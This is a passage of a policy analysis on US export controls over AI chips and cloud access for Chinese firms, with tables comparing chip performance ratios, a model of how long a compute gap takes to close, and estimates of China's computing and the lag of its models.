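The argument for the rule is that a chip's value lies in the calculations it does, so a company that trains a model on rented chips ends up with the same model as one that owns them. BIS's *News and Updates* presents the rule as a way to align the treatment of remote access with the existing controls on shipments. Before November, Chinese companies that could buy H200s only under strict conditions could rent better chips in Malaysia without those conditions. That gap is hard to defend if the controls on sales are worth having.

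The threshold also makes the rule more moderate than a ban. The rule does not affect university groups, start-ups or small research sites, and targets the clusters that can train large models.

### Objections

The most serious legal objection is that BIS may lack the authority to issue the rule. Congress gave it power over exports, and WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. BIS seems to have had the same doubt, because it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it was not yet law when BIS issued the rule. BIS can reply that it is regulating the shipment of chips according to their use, as it has long done with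 items for weapons programmes. That is a good answer for new shipments, but a weaker one for a Malaysian data centre that received its chips legally years ago and has now signed a new tenant.

Officials seem to have disagreed about the rule. BIS said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. The law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

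Enforcement will also be difficult, because customs officers can inspect shipments of chips but cannot see who is using a server remotely. BIS will depend on what data centres tell their suppliers, and a tenant that wants to hide its Chinese parent has a strong incentive to use an intermediary. BIS has tried to prepare for this by covering indirect access and by threatening import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

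Critics of export controls worry more broadly that the rule will push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. A team that rents Blackwells in Malaysia keeps writing programs for Nvidia's hardware. If it loses access to those chips, it has one less reason to put off the difficult move to Huawei's software, and every team that moves makes it easier for the next. Nvidia also loses sales, since Indosat and Aolani bought their chips to serve Chinese tenants.

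This is a drawback, but the rule is not its only cause. Beijing was already telling its companies to use Chinese chips where they could, and DeepSeek reportedly chose Ascend for its V5 model before BIS released the rule. Companies like ByteDance rented computing abroad because they thought Nvidia's chips were better, and they will probably keep trying to get them.

How far they can switch to Huawei's chips depends on how many Huawei can make. Matching the TPP of the 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would take about 162,000 Ascend 950DTs, roughly the number DeepSeek has reportedly ordered for a whole data centre. A Malaysian company could not easily install them for ByteDance, because BIS has warned companies everywhere that using advanced Chinese chips may break US law. The replacement cluster would almost certainly have to be in China, and ByteDance's researchers in Singapore would then have to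 log in from abroad.

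## How the computing gap moved between 2022 and 2026

A company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia has less computing immediately, but its research suffers later and perhaps much less. The computing gap between a restricted site and its company's best-equipped lab is therefore separate from the capability gap, which is the difference in what they can produce, such as the quality of their models or the experiments they can finish. Analysts usually measure the capability gap in months. A lab is eight months behind if its newest model matches the leader's from eight months ago.

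The two gaps can move separately because a lab can build on a model trained with someone else's computing. Microsoft's researchers in Beijing started rStar2-Agent from an open model by Alibaba, so they needed only 64 chips for a week.

### The best new chip, year by year

The table shows the TPP of the best data-centre chip Nvidia sold in the United States at each date, divided by the TPP of the best one a site in China could lawfully receive. It leaves out Huawei's Ascend chips because BIS presumes that using them breaks US law. The A800 was a version of the A100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China.

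| Date | What had just changed | Site in China (TPP) | United States (TPP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2022 | No controls yet | A100 (4,992) | A100 (4,992) | 1 |
| December 2022 | Rule: A100 and H100 need a licence | A800 (4,992) | H100 (15,824) | 3.2 |
| Mid-2023 | Chip: H800 | H800 (15,824) | H100 (15,824) | 1 |
| Mid-2024 | Rule: BIS drops the link-speed test | H20 (2,368) | H100 (15,824) | 6.7 |
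| Early 2025 | Chip: B200 | H20 (2,368) | B200 (about 36,000) | 15 |
| May 2025 | Rule: H20 needs a licence | None | B200 (about 36,000) | – |
| December 2025 | Rule: BIS licenses the H20. Chip: B300 | H20 (2,368) | B300 (about 60,000) | 25 |
| February 2026 | Rule: case-by-case review for the H200 | H200 (15,824) | B300 (about 60,000) | 3.8 |
| December 2026 | Chip: Rubin | H200 (15,824) | Rubin (about 140,000) | 8.8 |

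New rules pushed the ratio up in 2022 and 2023 and brought it down sharply in January 2026. In between, it rose because Nvidia kept improving the chips it sold everywhere else. The ratio went from under 7 to 25 between 2024 and the end of 2025, while the H20 stayed the same. After BIS relaxed its policy, Rubin more than doubled the ratio within a year. From the H100 to Rubin, the best chip's TPP grew about ninefold in four years, or 1.7-fold a year, so if BIS leaves a limit unchanged, the best chip's TPP relative to that limit grows at roughly the same rate.

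TPP doesn't measure link speed or memory bandwidth, so the ratio of 1 in mid-2023 doesn't reflect the H800's slow links. In December 2025 the H20 had half the memory bandwidth of the B300, and a year later the H200 had less than a quarter of Rubin's. Chip for chip, a site that mostly runs models therefore fell further behind that year, even though its TPP ratio improved from 25 to 8.8.

Running models is a growing part of AI development. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend a lot of their time running the model.

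The table shows what companies could lawfully buy, which is often more than what they received. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese buyers by early March 2026, then paused production to wait for Beijing's approval. A site in China that cannot get H200s has to use workstation and gaming cards below the 4,800 TPP threshold, and Rubin has at least 29 times the TPP of those cards.

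### Ageing stock and outside help

The ratio applies only to new purchases. A site's total computing also depends on how many chips it already has and how old they are. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a site started 2024 with a tenth of the computing of a lab growing at that rate and bought nothing for two years, the gap would have grown from 10-fold to 160-fold.

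Some Chinese institutions are still buying chips from before the controls. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American group that investigates illicit trade, covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American chips. The number is a minimum because public contracts don't capture every purchase. One state institute bought four A100s, a chip from 2020, and Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s along with ten gaming cards. Labs with good access to newer chips would be unlikely to buy these.

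Remote access can close the gap faster than any change in chip limits, as it did for Chinese companies renting Blackwells in Southeast Asia. Smuggling also adds chips, but governments can reduce it. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

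Better algorithms also help a restricted site, but the lead lab can use them too. They therefore leave the computing gap unchanged and shorten the time lag it represents.

### How long a site takes to catch up

Suppose the lead lab has G times the site's computing today. The site's computing grows s-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result a-fold a year. After t years, the site can do what would now take (s × a)ᵗ times its present computing. It reaches the lead lab's present level when that number equals G, which gives:

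**t = ln G ÷ ln(s × a)**

For a gap of 10, growth of 1.5 and an algorithmic gain of 6:

**t = ln 10 ÷ ln 9 = 2.30 ÷ 2.20 ≈ 1.05 years**

The site can do in about a year what the lead lab can do now. Without better algorithms it would need 5.7 years.

The time needed to close a gap grows with the logarithm of its size, so a gap of 100 takes 2.1 years, only twice as long as a gap of 10. The site with a single eight-chip server, whose company has 1,000 H100s, would need about 2.2 years.

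If the lead lab's computing grows fourfold a year and the site's grows 1.5-fold, a tenfold gap becomes 27-fold after one year and 71-fold after two. The time the site needs to reach the lead lab's level rises from about 13 months to 18 and then 23. On these assumptions, the site falls another five months behind every year, even though its own research keeps improving quickly.

The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. To see how much capability rises with computing alone, they compared models within three of Meta's LLaMA families, each built with one recipe at several sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement in newer models to better algorithms, and concluded that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

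That is a middle estimate in a range from no gain to a 50-fold gain. The LLaMA 2 family implies a 4-fold gain and the LLaMA 3.1 family a 20-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. With a 50-fold gain, the site in the example would need only about six months.

### Why a restricted site may get less of the gain

Some algorithmic improvements work well only at large scale. The Transformer, for example, replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers. Earlier work had put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold. According to the paper, the gain for a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware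 in the same period.

A 20-fold gain in ten years is about 1.35-fold a year. Even the smaller experiments at Microsoft's Beijing lab used far more than 10¹⁶ operations, so the lab should have gained more than this, though perhaps less than a company training the largest models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a lower estimate for small scale, counting only about 2.6-fold of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 as independent of scale.

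Secrecy can also slow the gain, because leading companies publish little about their newest methods. The same paper uses an estimate that algorithms made open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year at a fixed score on a science test. This measures the cost of running a model, so it is only a rough guide to training, but it is probably closer than the figure of 6 to the gain an outsider can get.

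| Yearly algorithmic gain | Basis | Time to reach the lead lab's present level (G = 10, s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 13 months |
| 3.2 | Open-weight models, cost of running them | 18 months |
| 1.35 | Very small training runs | 3.3 years |
| 1 | No gain | 5.7 years |

A company's research site abroad is often better placed than a local start-up because it can use the parent company's work. Tesla can send its Shanghai engineers a base model that builds on what its American team has learned. Microsoft could share its internal methods with its Beijing staff, although it has kept some work from them. A Chinese start-up has to rediscover what American labs don't publish, which takes experiments and therefore chips. Qian lists the shortage of computing among the reasons Chinese labs struggle to recruit researchers from the United States, because it leaves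 less freedom to try new ideas.

### How much computing China has

Estimates of China's computing range from about 5% to about 12% of the world's, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% of the world's AI computing |
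| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10%, against 72% in the United States |
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | Bought, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips | About 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the world's |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing equal to one H100, usually measured by total processing performance (TPP). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, made its estimate in two ways. Aqib Zakaria added up every source of chips he could find and got a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. His colleague Nick Corvino, who had not seen that result, worked out how much computing China's AI companies would need to train and run their models and got 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring but weak evidence, since Corvino admits that his method involved a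 good deal of guessing.

Smuggled chips are among the largest unknowns. Epoch AI estimates that they amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, but the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Rented chips are also hard to count. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Business Standard reports. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, suggests that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could already be adding more than 60% to what Chinese companies have at home. That would make rented chips about 38% of the total. Both estimates came before the November 2026 rule took effect.

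If a third of the chips inside China are smuggled and Chinese companies rent a quarter of all the computing they use, only about half of that computing comes from chips that they bought legally or that Chinese companies made. This figure is rough because the estimates are for different dates, but it suggests that enforcement affects China's computing about as much as the thresholds do.

### The lag of Chinese models

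Chinese models are less far behind than the computing gap alone would predict. 80,000 Hours says that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing. That ratio is probably based on who owns the chips, since the ratio based on where they are located is about 7. Computing sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. With a gap of 16, growth of 2.5 and an algorithmic gain of 6, the formula gives a lag of 12 months. The researchers whom 80,000 Hours cites estimated 13 months, but the observed lag is about six and a half.

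Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The lag was never under four months and once reached 14. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, the kind most Chinese labs release, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, gave several models the same questions in five subjects and estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included two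 that are not public.

An eight-month gap can mean a large difference in performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as good. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI also found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the best American models in computer security, although Axios had responded to Kimi K3's release with *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

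Distillation probably explains much of the difference between the expected lag and the observed one. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap and is worth as much as four times as many chips, according to 80,000 Hours. These two figures are consistent, since four times the chips would reduce a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one, which is half as large on a logarithmic scale.

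The lag has also not grown in the way the chip ratio would suggest. The British institute put the gap for open models at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap narrowed partly while the chip ratio was at its highest. The ratio describes what a site can buy lawfully, but Chinese companies were also renting computing, smuggling chips and distilling models.

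### What happened to research output

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the output of foreign-owned labs in China before and after the controls. The closest evidence covers whole countries. Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, and credited China with 41% of top AI papers, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). China's researchers evidently kept publishing, but the share of papers doesn't reflect how much computing each one needed.

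Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a House committee that limited access to computing and capital was one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models and on putting AI to use. If so, the controls may have changed what labs study while leaving the number of papers about the same. The papers from Microsoft's Beijing lab are consistent with that, but the lab's interest in small models began before the controls.

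A convincing study would record the chips and running time used for each paper and compare a restricted lab with the same company's labs elsewhere. It would also need to track researchers who moved, since a scientist who leaves Beijing for Vancouver lowers one lab's output and raises the other's. Many papers don't include the location of the chips, so even such a study would leave some doubt about which sites were short of computing.

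### From a country to a single site

National figures are useful for a site that depends on the local market. If Chinese data centres are short of good chips, a foreign company's lab in Shanghai will face high prices and long waits when it tries to rent them. The national stock also gives a rough idea of how much computing the lab's Chinese competitors can offer when they try to hire its staff.

The figures are a poor measure of the computing available to a site that can log in to its parent's servers. China's share of the world's computing could halve without affecting a Microsoft researcher in Beijing who uses Azure machines in Ireland. But Tesla's Shanghai centre can't use the company's computing in Texas to process its Chinese video, because that video has to stay in China.

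Companies also share the national total unevenly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 3% of ChinaTalk's national total, whereas most university labs would have only dozens of chips. Even the leading AI companies use only part of the world's computing, since much of it serves customers or does other work. The ratio of two countries' computing is therefore a poor estimate of the ratio between two labs.

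A small share of the national total can be enough for serious research. The 2,300 Blackwell chips INF Tech rented in Jakarta come to only 0.2% of China's estimated computing, but 2,300 B200s running at 35% of their peak speed could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) says the rented chips were orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model, which seems too strong, though newer frontier models may need much more computing than V3.

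The lag between Chinese and American models is even harder to apply to a single site. The best Chinese model may be seven months behind the best American one, but any lab can download it if its developer releases the parameters. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that this sharing helps China work close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing. A foreign-owned lab can benefit in the same way without training a large model itself.

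### Whether the controls work better with time

Supporters of the controls expect them to have more effect each year. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's demand for computing is growing exponentially, so its chip shortage will get worse. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029, which is an argument for keeping the limits tight. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and would benefit from both measures, so there is reason to treat its estimate with some caution.

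Opponents reply that controls push China to replace what it cannot buy. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Tan adds that the United States can cut off rented computing only once, and that doing so may speed up China's own chip industry. Nover's *Did Biden’s chip rules go too far?* quotes a further objection from Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, that the controls assume better algorithms "can't substitute for compute".

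Feldgoise's objection is weaker than it sounds if both sides get the same algorithms. A sixfold efficiency gain shortens the lag that a given computing gap causes, but a lab with ten times the chips can still run ten times as many experiments. The objection is much stronger if the aim is to keep a specific capability out of reach, because the computing needed to train it eventually falls to a level any lab can manage.

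Epoch AI's research gives the best evidence on how far Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, which puts Huawei's share under 4%. Fast memory is the main obstacle, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to fall to about 1% by 2028 if the company has to rely on Chinese memory alone. On paper, Nvidia's B300 is about 7 times as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027.

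The same research projects that substitution will speed up later. Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, and Epoch AI expects this to fall to 11 times by 2028. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly doubling its output every year from 2026. That is still slower than the 2.5-fold annual growth in worldwide sales. Both sides of the debate can therefore be right for several years, because China can make many more chips and still fall further behind in total computing.

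Substitution also helps some sites much more than others. A Chinese company's lab in Beijing benefits from every improvement in Ascend chips, but an American company's lab nearby does not as long as BIS warns that using them may be a crime. The controls can therefore only get tighter for the American lab unless BIS raises its limits or leaves remote access open.

The main reason to doubt supporters of the controls is that Chinese models did not fall further behind between 2023 and mid-2026, as supporters would have expected. Their best answer is that the controls had large loopholes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that the lag of open models, then three to six months, could grow to about nine months as access to rented computing closes and American companies make distillation harder. The article also cites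 a report that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

These are early signs, and the distillation crackdown may be the larger cause. The November rule's grace period runs until February, so the rule will have had little effect on the computing used for models released before then.
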